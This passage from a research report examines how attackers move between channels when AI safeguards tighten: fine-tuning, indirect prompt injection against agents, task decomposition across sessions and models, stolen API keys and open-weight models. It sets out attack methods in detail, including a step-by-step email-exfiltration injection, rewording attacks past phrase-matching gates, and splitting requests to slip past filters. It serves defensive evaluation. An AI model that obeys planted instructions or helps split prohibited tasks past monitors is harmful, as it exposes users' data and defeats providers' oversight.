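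Halawi, Davies, Murphy and their colleagues all trained models on example answers. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of how exposed the newest fine-tunable models are. Microsoft's current guide still mentions safety evaluations of tuned models, but it does not report how often those evaluations catch attacks.

### What closing the service costs

Whatever OpenAI's reason, closing a fine-tuning service is a defence, because it prevents new attacks through that service without having to distinguish honest customers from attackers. But OpenAI will keep running existing tuned models until it retires the models they are based on, so an attacker who trained one before the closure may still be able to use it. Accounts that still have access to fine-tuning also become more valuable to steal.

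When providers limit fine-tuning, much of the harm falls on honest customers. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft says that hundreds of its customers have run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters reports that prompts and document retrieval cannot keep a personality consistent. A reply to *Request*, a forum post by Austin, describes a Korean document-editing service that runs on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. The service's operator expects a "painful" move to another platform if Google does not offer fine-tuning on a newer model.

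Keeping the service open with stricter checks can also cause problems for customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer reports that a model for planning data analysis failed OpenAI's safety tests, although a model trained on the same data had passed earlier. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Forum complaints show what can go wrong for customers, but not how often it happens.

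### Strong in chat, weak in fine-tuning

Suppose a tester compares two models, A and B, for an attacker with one harmful goal and 40 hours to spend. Model A has strong defences against prompts and weak ones against fine-tuning, while model B is moderately protected on both channels. All the figures are invented, and they count the fee for a training job as hours of work:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
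| One chat attempt | 10 hours, 2% success | 5 hours, 10% success |
| One fine-tuning attempt | 5 hours, 50% success | 20 hours, 40% success |
| Average cost to success through chat | 500 hours | 50 hours |
| Average cost to success through fine-tuning | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Success within 40 hours through chat | 8% | 57% |
| Success within 40 hours through fine-tuning | 99.6% | 64% |
| Cheapest route | 10 hours | 50 hours |

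An attacker who can choose either channel needs only 10 hours to break model A, a fifth of the time needed for model B. A chat-only test would still rank model A far ahead, and averaging the times for the two channels would also favour it, at 255 hours against 50.

The gap is wider for an attacker with many goals. One tuned model can answer many harmful requests, so ten goals might still take little more than 10 hours, compared with 5,000 hours if each goal needed its own chat jailbreak.

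If no other channel were open, closing model A's fine-tuning service would leave attackers with a fastest route of 500 hours. Vetting customers would slow attackers less, but honest customers could keep using the service. If an attacker needed 60 hours to get a fraudulent company approved, the average time to a first success would rise from 10 hours to 70. If the developer also banned the company after each failed job, every attempt would take 65 hours and half would succeed, for an average of 130 hours.

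A tester should also find out which layer makes model A resistant to attack in chat. If it is trained refusal, fine-tuning may remove most of the protection. If it is a set of classifiers that also cover tuned models, the attacker still has to get past them after fine-tuning. To estimate how much protection would remain, the tester can attack a version of the model without refusal training but with its classifiers on.

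## Movement to tool outputs and other content the model reads

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the customer by planting text for the model to read. This differs from jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, where the attacker is a customer who wants something the developer prohibits.

### How planted text hijacks an agent

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by opening web pages, running code or sending email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, gives the example of an agent with access to someone's inbox. The attack works like this:

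1. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden text, which tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to the attacker.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the inbox.
3. The agent's software adds the emails to the model's input, alongside the user's request.
4. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and calls the email tool.
5. The tool sends the messages, because the user has allowed the agent to send email.

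The attacker needs only a way to put text where an agent will read it, not an account with the developer. They can send the same email to a thousand inboxes with no extra effort. Anthropic notes that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. An agent that can read the inbox but can't send anything out couldn't forward the messages, though it could still produce a misleading summary.

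The planted text can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it would happen in normal use.

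### Why resistance to jailbreaks does not carry over

A jailbreak is a request for something prohibited, so a model or classifier can check it for harmful content. A prompt injection might tell an agent to forward emails, which is an ordinary task that the agent should do if the user requests it. To resist the injection, the model has to identify who gave the instruction. A classifier trained to detect weapons advice will not flag the injection.

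A Claude model that refuses more of its user's malicious requests can still be more vulnerable to indirect injections. Without extra safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 85.7% of malicious computer tasks requested by its user, compared with 93.8% for Claude Opus 5. But on an indirect injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5.

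A model can also be more vulnerable to malicious instructions from its user than to those planted in tool outputs. In *ChannelGuard*, Llama 3.1 followed 77% of malicious instructions in the user's prompt but none of the 30 in tool outputs. Developers therefore have to test injections separately, whatever the model's jailbreak results.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

Astra improved on earlier results in two injection tests. It resisted 99.79% of queries in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold in the internal test but only about threefold in the external one.

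The difference in counting explains part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%, but 15 independent tries at 0.21% each would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time. The attacks also differed. OpenAI generated the internal ones with GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the internal test may resemble the attacks Astra was trained on.

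Gray Swan's attacks came from public competitions in which people tried to hijack frontier models. Anthropic, which reports results on a nearly identical set of 1,804 attacks, says that Gray Swan removed duplicates and chose attacks that worked across many models. These attacks would probably work better than a typical attacker's first idea. But nobody designed this fixed set specifically to beat Astra, so a skilled attacker who studied the model might do better.

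Neither figure estimates how often Astra gets hijacked in everyday use, since most pages and emails contain no attack. The internal result is also an average over many attacks, and an attacker would send out the one that works best. If one hidden text succeeds half the time, it would hijack about 500 of every thousand agents that read it, even if the average across all attacks is low.

### Results by surface

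A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a browser, a coding tool or a desktop it controls by clicking. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, general tool use and computer use. These are the reported rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
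| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Small differences in this table mean little because the models were tested with different safeguards. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection but with their general misuse classifiers. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled. The public version of Gemini may have had extra protection.

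The choice of attacks also affects the results. Opus 5 had a rate of 4.8% on the September edition of the benchmark, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The Decoder reports that its rate was 2.0% on an earlier edition. The test setup also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

For Fable 5.1, most of the successful attacks were in computer use, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. Anthropic's other tests give a very different ranking:

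| Surface and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
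| Browser, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The added safeguards are probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second classifier also checked the agent's actions and could block dangerous ones, so an attack had to get past both checks.

Coding looks almost safe on Gray Swan's benchmark but least safe in Anthropic's tests, mainly because the attackers were different. Gray Swan trained the stronger automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used to test it. Anthropic considers this unrealistically generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. Even so, the stronger attacker reversed the ranking of two models. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1, with an attack success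 rate of 2.68% compared with 9.26%, but its rate rose to 90.93% against the stronger one.

According to VentureBeat, February results showed that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all injections in a constrained coding environment, while attacks on its use of a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The much higher success rates for coding attacks in September do not show that attackers moved from computer use to coding, because the models, environments and attackers all changed, and a better attack is enough to explain the increase.

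Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, which would protect most people from an injection sent once to many users. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, only two fewer than before, so the probes would do little to stop someone who can keep attacking the same target.

The browser result of 0 successes in 110 scenarios comes from attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not show how well attacks adapted to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards would work. Even for attacks of this kind, the result is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Anthropic upgraded the model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so all these figures are for the previous version.

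### A safeguard that opened another route

Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 worked because of a safeguard that limits the help malicious users can get with cyberattacks. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and it is easier to hijack.

In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful injection came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Injections must therefore have succeeded in nearly nine in ten of the requests that went to Opus 4.8. In the browser test, older models accounted for 21 of the 29 successful injections.

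Fable 5.1 might also have failed against the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 received only the requests that the classifier flagged, and these may have contained the most dangerous injections. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 4.8 did no worse than Fable 5.1. A developer that adds a fallback to prevent misuse should still repeat its injection tests with the fallback switched on, because testing the new model alone would miss attacks that succeed against the fallback model.

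### Recording which layer stopped each attack

*ChannelGuard* proposes a defence for systems in which one model plans a task, others carry out parts of it and another writes the final answer. A gate checks text at each handoff, including when a tool returns a result. It compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases, using numerical representations of their meaning, and takes the closest match as the risk score:

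risk = the highest value of cos(sentence, phrase) across all sentences and phrases

Cosine similarity, written cos, is close to 1 when a sentence and a phrase have very similar representations. The gate blocks text that scores 0.60 or more. Between 0.42 and 0.60 it keeps only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it passes the full text. Each check takes about 5 milliseconds and doesn't require calling a language model.

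The gate on tool outputs blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models. However, without the gate, four of the models resisted all 30 and the fifth, Qwen3, failed on only two. The experiment therefore shows that the gate detects these attacks, but gives little evidence of how many hijackings it would prevent. The attacks also only had to make a harmless marker appear in the final answer, which is much simpler than stealing data through a real tool.

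Attacks reworded to avoid the listed phrases while keeping their meaning succeeded 57–67% of the time with the gates in place, almost the same as without them. The comparison groups these with attacks through the user's prompt, so it does not directly measure reworded tool outputs. But the tool gate uses the same phrase list and would probably miss them too. An attacker blocked by the gate could then get through by rewording the attack, without switching channels.

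A language-model classifier was much better at stopping attacks in the user's prompt. It stopped every reworded attack on the two open models, though 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. Because it checked only the user's prompt, it could not stop an attack that arrived later through a tool.

*ChannelGuard* recommends that testers report which layer stopped each attack along with the success rate. The table does this for 90 attacks on each model, 30 through tool outputs and 60 through stored memory:

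| Model | Stopped without gates | Stopped with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Azure | Provider's filter 54, model 36 | Gates 32, provider's filter 22, model 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model 90 | Gates 36, model 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model 90 | Gates 50, model 40 |
| Qwen3 | Model 84 (6 attacks succeeded) | Gates 90 |
| Llama 3.1 | Model 90 | Gates 90 |

With the gates on, attacks have a success rate of zero against all five systems. If attackers learned to reword these attacks to get past the gates, the two Claude models might still resist them, as they did without any gates, but the Qwen3 system would again depend on a model that let six through.

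The method credits only the first layer that stops an attack, so on Llama the gates get credit for 90 attacks that the model would have handled anyway. To find out whether a layer is necessary, a tester has to switch it off and repeat the attacks. *ChannelGuard* did this for malicious instructions in the user's prompt. Without the gate on that prompt, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 73% on Qwen3 and from 10% to 77% on Llama, while removing any other single gate barely changed it.

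A record of which layer stopped each attack is most useful in a displacement test when it covers every channel. If the same layer stops most attacks through web pages, email and files, one method of bypassing it could work through all three.

### Hijacking combined with ordinary software flaws

An attacker can also use planted instructions to make another weakness exploitable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts for a user on a remote computer. CAISI found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked their use.

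The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections. Under certain circumstances, the combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and then impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

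A software security team working alone might have given the two flaws a low priority, and a team testing only the model might have considered the hijacking harmless if the agent had few permissions. CAISI found the danger because its team combined expertise in both fields. The case resembles displacement because the testers changed method after meeting an obstacle, but the obstacle was part of the product's original design, so there was no fix whose effect anyone could measure.

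### Requests divided between text and images

Models that accept images give attackers another way to get harmful content past a filter. A user might show the model a picture of a prohibited item and ask in text how to make "this". The picture and the text are each harmless alone, so a filter has to judge them together.

A simpler version puts the whole request in the image. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmful user requests accompanied by harmless placeholder text. Text-only filters blocked none of them. When another step transcribed the image first, the filters blocked 67–90%, which suggests that they had failed because they couldn't read the request.

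The transcription led LlamaGuard-3 to block 70 percentage points more attacks and 9 points more harmless requests, and WildGuard to block 84 points more attacks and 69 points more harmless requests. The harmless requests were designed to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer wrongful refusals.

Zhang and colleagues then considered an attacker who could choose among eleven disguises, six using images and five using text, and counted a harmful goal as reached if any disguise worked. Against one of the two models they tested, the attacker reached 89% of goals with no filter and 66% with the best filter. When transcription and decoding were added to the best filter, the attacker still reached 68%. Each disguise worked on different requests, so blocking the image disguises left enough others to reach about as many goals as before.

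Averaging across the disguises would have hidden this, because a single disguise succeeded only about 17% of the time against the best filter. The result shows that substitutes were available, although nobody in the experiment chose to switch. Screening both the transcription and the decoded request reduced the attacker's success further, to 43–69% depending on the filter and model, but the better-calibrated filters then caused 83–91% of the harmless requests to be refused.

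These experiments don't show whether filters assess text and images together, because the accompanying text was only a placeholder. A tester could check this by presenting the same request entirely in text, entirely in an image, and split between the two. A filter that blocks the first two versions but misses the third can read both channels but fails to combine them. OpenAI tests Astra on prohibited requests that combine text and images, and reports general improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores measure whether the model's response was safe, so they can't show whether a separate filter would have caught the request.

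Deployed products also have gaps in what their filters cover. When the UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, it found configurations of OpenAI's products in which harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI then changed the configurations.

### Did safer chat push attackers towards agents?

People who attack through chat mostly have different goals from people who use prompt injection, so the two usually fail the test for substitutable channels. A possible exception is an attacker who hijacks a vetted customer's agent to get help that the attacker can't get through their own account.

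A simpler reason to expect more injections is that agents are spreading. Anthropic notes that any page a browsing agent visits could contain an attack. Anthropic's own browser extension for Claude went from a research preview to a beta open to all Max plan subscribers. Wider access gives attackers more potential victims and makes planted text more profitable, even if chat safeguards stay the same.

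The tests in this section cannot separate the two explanations, because the organisers told people or programs to attack agents. Records of real attacks could help if investigators adjust for how much people use agents. Suppose a company detects 100 injections in a million agent sessions one year and 900 in ten million the next. The count has risen ninefold, but the rate per million sessions has fallen from 100 to 90. If the company had strengthened its chat safeguards in between, the higher count would look like displacement even though the rate had fallen.

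Displacement would be more plausible if the rate per session rose soon after a chat fix, and rose more in products that received the fix than in similar products that did not. Tracing attackers across both channels is harder here than for fine-tuning, because someone who plants text in a web page may have no account with the developer. The addresses that receive stolen data might link attacks in the two channels, but only if the same people left comparable traces when they attacked chat.

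Attackers are more likely to move from one surface to another. Someone who wants a programmer's passwords could plant instructions in a web page, an email or a software package, and any of these may expose them. Fable 5.1's safeguards stopped every attack in the browser test but let through 12.8% of attempts by the stronger attacker in the coding test. The two tests used different attacks, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, a developer that strengthens browser protection should check whether attackers move to coding tools.

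## Movement across sessions, accounts and models

An attacker can also spread one task over several conversations, accounts or models, so that no single exchange contains anything a safeguard would block. An attacker can do some of this splitting within one long conversation, but a monitor that reads the whole conversation has all the pieces. When the pieces are in separate conversations, the same monitor reads only one at a time.

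### What one conversation reveals

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each request in a split-up task is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the requests are independent evidence, the provider's suspicion depends on how many of them it can link:

| Requests linked to the same user | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.09% |
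| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 86% |

An attacker who sends all ten requests from one account stands out if the provider looks at them together. If the attacker instead sends two from each of five accounts, every account stays at 0.09%. In practice, evidence builds up more slowly, because an honest security researcher also asks many related questions.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes permissible steps combined in this way, and the company assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns. Its three catastrophic scenarios are a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. A test that grades responses one at a time cannot answer that question, because every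 response might pass even if the operation succeeds.

### Harm from harmless answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what an attacker learns, whether or not any single answer breaks a rule. They compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a prohibited question before and after using the model:

leakage = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

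Multiplying by the final confidence keeps trivial gains from scoring as high as serious ones. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second.

In their experiment, a small attacker model wrote innocent-looking subquestions, sent them to a larger model and combined the answers. A safety filter checked the larger model's inputs and outputs. The prohibited questions were multiple-choice items on hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter flagged as unsafe. For comparison, Glukhov and colleagues ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which the attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt:

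| Attacker model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Moving from 25% to 81% confidence, for example, gives a leakage of 0.95. Decomposition extracted more information in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. The filter also flagged decomposition less often. An attack typically took six exchanges, and with Llama as the attacker, the filter flagged only about one exchange in every 33 biology attacks.

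PAIR was at a disadvantage because it had to get a clear answer to a question the filter already classified as unsafe, so a better jailbreak might have eliminated the difference. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than completing a dangerous project.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a defence which limits this leakage must also limit what honest users can learn about overlapping subjects. One defence they analyse returns the real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. Suppose a single answer can leak at most 1 unit and the provider wants to keep the total to no more than 0.5. If the attacker gets only one answer, the model can give the real answer half the time. If the attacker can collect ten answers from conversations the provider cannot link, the limit per answer falls to 0.05, and the model can give everyone, including honest users, the real answer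 only 5% of the time. A provider that can link the conversations can do better by restricting only the people who have already collected many pieces.

Private data can leak in a similar way to dangerous knowledge. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models correctly refused to reveal a secret in their input, but their harmless outputs carried information about it. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning extracted full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Here too, a filter that checks outputs for a forbidden answer would find none.

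### Combining a capable model with a compliant one

Decomposition is more effective when the attacker has a second model that does not refuse. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker one. A person decided how to split some of the tasks. For others, the weaker model proposed related harmless tasks, then used the stronger model's solutions as examples.

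The table shows the share of tasks completed. For each model alone, it gives the better result of asking outright and, where they tested it, splitting the task but using only that model:

| Task | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
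| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

Llama succeeded only 3.3% of the time when it did every part of the split task, so splitting alone was not enough. Using both models raised the rate to 42.7%, and the stronger one never had to produce anything harmful. The gain was especially large because Llama could barely do the task alone. Mistral's success rate only doubled, and Mixtral's rose from 25.3% to 31.3% on the same coding task.

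Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding tasks, GPT-4 judged the results, and no security experts checked them. Jones and colleagues also made only limited attempts to jailbreak the stronger models, so the study does not show that combining models works better than a good jailbreak.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Open-weight models have improved so much since 2024 that an attacker may need a closed model only for the hardest steps. Attackers also now commonly combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of threat actors who use several models, and in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a lone French-speaking hacktivist had AI agents vet findings from different models. Neither company measured how much combining models helped.

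### Linking conversations and accounts

Providers can try to put the pieces back together, but each way of doing so has a gap:

| Defence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context kept across conversations | The monitor can connect steps that look harmless separately | It needs stored history and a reliable link to one person |
| Account risk thresholds | Repeated suspicious requests lead to a review | The attacker can open or steal another account |
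| End-user identifiers on APIs | The provider can act against one user of a customer's app | The customer has to supply them |
| Stricter refusals for flagged accounts | The attacker gets less help without a full ban | Honest specialists lose help too |
| Identity checks | A replacement account costs more | Criminals can use other people's identities |

For Astra, OpenAI widened the context its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, or to get practical help with biological weapons, can bring an account under review. An attacker whose requests all look innocent may never be classed as high-risk, so the wider context helps most against people whose earlier requests looked suspicious.

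Many people use a model through another company's app, which may send thousands of users' requests through one API account. OpenAI lets the app's developer attach a safety identifier to each user's traffic. If the developer leaves it out, an attacker can hide among the app's other users, and OpenAI may have to choose between tolerating the attack and restricting the whole app. If the developer is the attacker, they can invent a new identifier for every request.

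Flagged accounts can get a stricter version of Astra that refuses most cyber requests with both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI trained a similar setting for biology, where Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses. That score measures how the model behaves once the setting is on, not whether OpenAI turns it on for the right people.

### False positives and privacy

Attackers are rare, so most of the accounts that even an accurate detector flags will belong to honest users. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 90 attacker accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. Banning every flagged account would be hard to defend, so it makes sense to start with closer monitoring or stricter refusals.

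OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and expects it to affect some valuable defensive work. The company's safety checks may also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI can invite flagged users to apply for vetted access, which gives legitimate researchers a way to resume their work but requires them to reveal more about themselves.

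Linking conversations also requires keeping information about them. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will not retain their data, and it keeps this promise when it monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. A provider could store a risk score and delete the text, but then neither the user nor a reviewer could check whether the score was fair. Tracking a person across companies would intrude more on privacy, because the companies would have to share information about people who may have done nothing wrong.

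### Vetted accounts and stolen keys

Stealing a vetted account could help an attacker with more than exploit creation. Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders, also raises Astra's completion rate on simulated attacks for security testing from 7.4% to 76.9%. The attacker would still face limits, because Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests under this setting.

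OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. This protects against account theft, but an approved user could still work outside the agreed scope, a risk OpenAI includes in its threat model. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval.

Attackers are already stealing access to ordinary accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who took API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software, from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. This undermines account-level detection because each account contains only part of the attacker's activity, mixed with the owner's.

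A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole keys from an AI vendor's evaluation system and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Other groups have also sought restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A tester who lists the channels to a restricted model should therefore include outside partners who hold credentials for it.

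GTG-50020 also shows the limits of identity checks. On financial exchanges and online marketplaces, the group built up a stock of verified accounts and hijacked sessions in which genuine customers had just proved who they were. The targets were not AI companies, but similar methods could defeat an AI company's checks. Even so, checks increase the resources an attacker needs to succeed.

### Open-weight models as the outside option

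An attacker can switch to an open-weight model even if a provider links its accounts well. Nobody can ban users from a private copy or monitor what they do with it, and users can often train away its refusals. The more capable the open model is, the more this limits the value of hardening a closed one.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier in cyberattack capability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers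 the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it did worse. It occasionally refused the narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Lyptus Research reached a similar estimate, according to The Decoder, with open models trailing the best closed models by 5.7 months. It measures a model's ability by how long the hardest tasks it can complete would take a human, and found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, open models would handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

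The gap may be wider for the most dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on tests by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, in which leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 produced none. AISI had also warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April. OpenAI released Astra after that estimate.

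If an open model can already write a convincing scam email, making a closed model refuse mostly changes which model the scammer uses, and the closed model's developer loses the chance to detect the scammer. But strong safeguards on closed models may stop attacks that require a kind of exploit only those models can produce.

AISI estimates that even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep a typical new cyber ability from attackers for only about 4 to 7 months. It describes this as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix weaknesses. Hardening the safeguards is therefore worth more if defenders get early access and use it. A developer should also repeat its assessment whenever a stronger open model appears.

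Attackers seek stolen API keys, which suggests that many still prefer closed models. But price may partly explain this preference, since a stolen key costs the thief nothing to use, while an open model needs hardware or a paid host.

### What real attackers did after a block

Companies that investigate misuse occasionally see the same people again. These cases come closest to displacement, and each has another plausible explanation:

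| Case | What investigators found | Other explanation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation "A2Z" | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024, and Anthropic later disrupted an operation linked to the same actor | The actor may have used both services all along | OpenAI |
| Political campaign in Kenya | OpenAI reported repeat offenders on its platform, and Anthropic then found an operation on Claude | The work on Claude may have begun before any ban | Anthropic |
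| Russian-speaking malware developer | ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and the developer obtained harmless-looking components | The developer may have worked this way anyway | OpenAI |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts | Extra accounts also get around usage limits | Anthropic |
| GTG-50020 | The group switched from its own keys to stolen ones | The stolen keys were free and hid the group's identity | Anthropic |

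People can return to the same service after a ban. "Stop News", a probably Russian influence operation, returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had disrupted it, this time to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

The clearest changes of method happened within a single service. When Claude refused to help a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources, which was probably less dangerous for the people it had wanted to name. An operation aimed at Malaysian voters responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and continued to build the same system. In both cases Anthropic could see the refusal and the change that followed, so these are examples of displacement of method by real attackers.

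These cases don't show how common displacement is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Attackers who gave up after a refusal or moved to a private copy of an open model would be unlikely to appear in such a report. Companies are most likely to notice a move between two services that share information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenya case. OpenAI says it cannot independently verify what the malware developer did outside its platform, so the amount of harm may be unknown even when a change of method is well documented.

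Only one case of misuse that Anthropic reported between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Attackers may have avoided these models because of the safeguards, but they may also have lacked access to them, found older models good enough, or used Fable or Mythos without Anthropic noticing.

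To estimate how often bans lead operators to move to other services, companies would have to follow every operator they banned, including those who never came back, and record when each first appeared on another service. They would also need a comparison group of similar operators they had detected but not yet banned, since some attackers try new models even when nobody blocks them. Leaving known attackers active for comparison would be hard to justify, but companies could use existing delays between detection and enforcement.

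## Combining the channels into one result

Testers who have measured several channels still need one statement about the whole system, and the rule they use to combine the results can change their conclusion. Suppose an attacker can reach the same harmful result through a single prompt, a long conversation or a fine-tuning service. The figures below are invented, and every attempt is independent of the others:

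| Channel | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Time per attempt | Average time to success | Success within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.1% | 10% | 1 minute | 17 hours | 91% |
| Long conversation | 0.5% | 39% | 10 minutes | 33 hours | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | 2% | 87% | 4 hours | 200 hours | 18% |

If p is the success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average rate across the three channels is only 0.87%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts through fine-tuning has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would take 400 hours. An attacker with 40 hours has time for only ten fine-tuning attempts and would do much better with single prompts, even though that channel has the lowest success rate per attempt.

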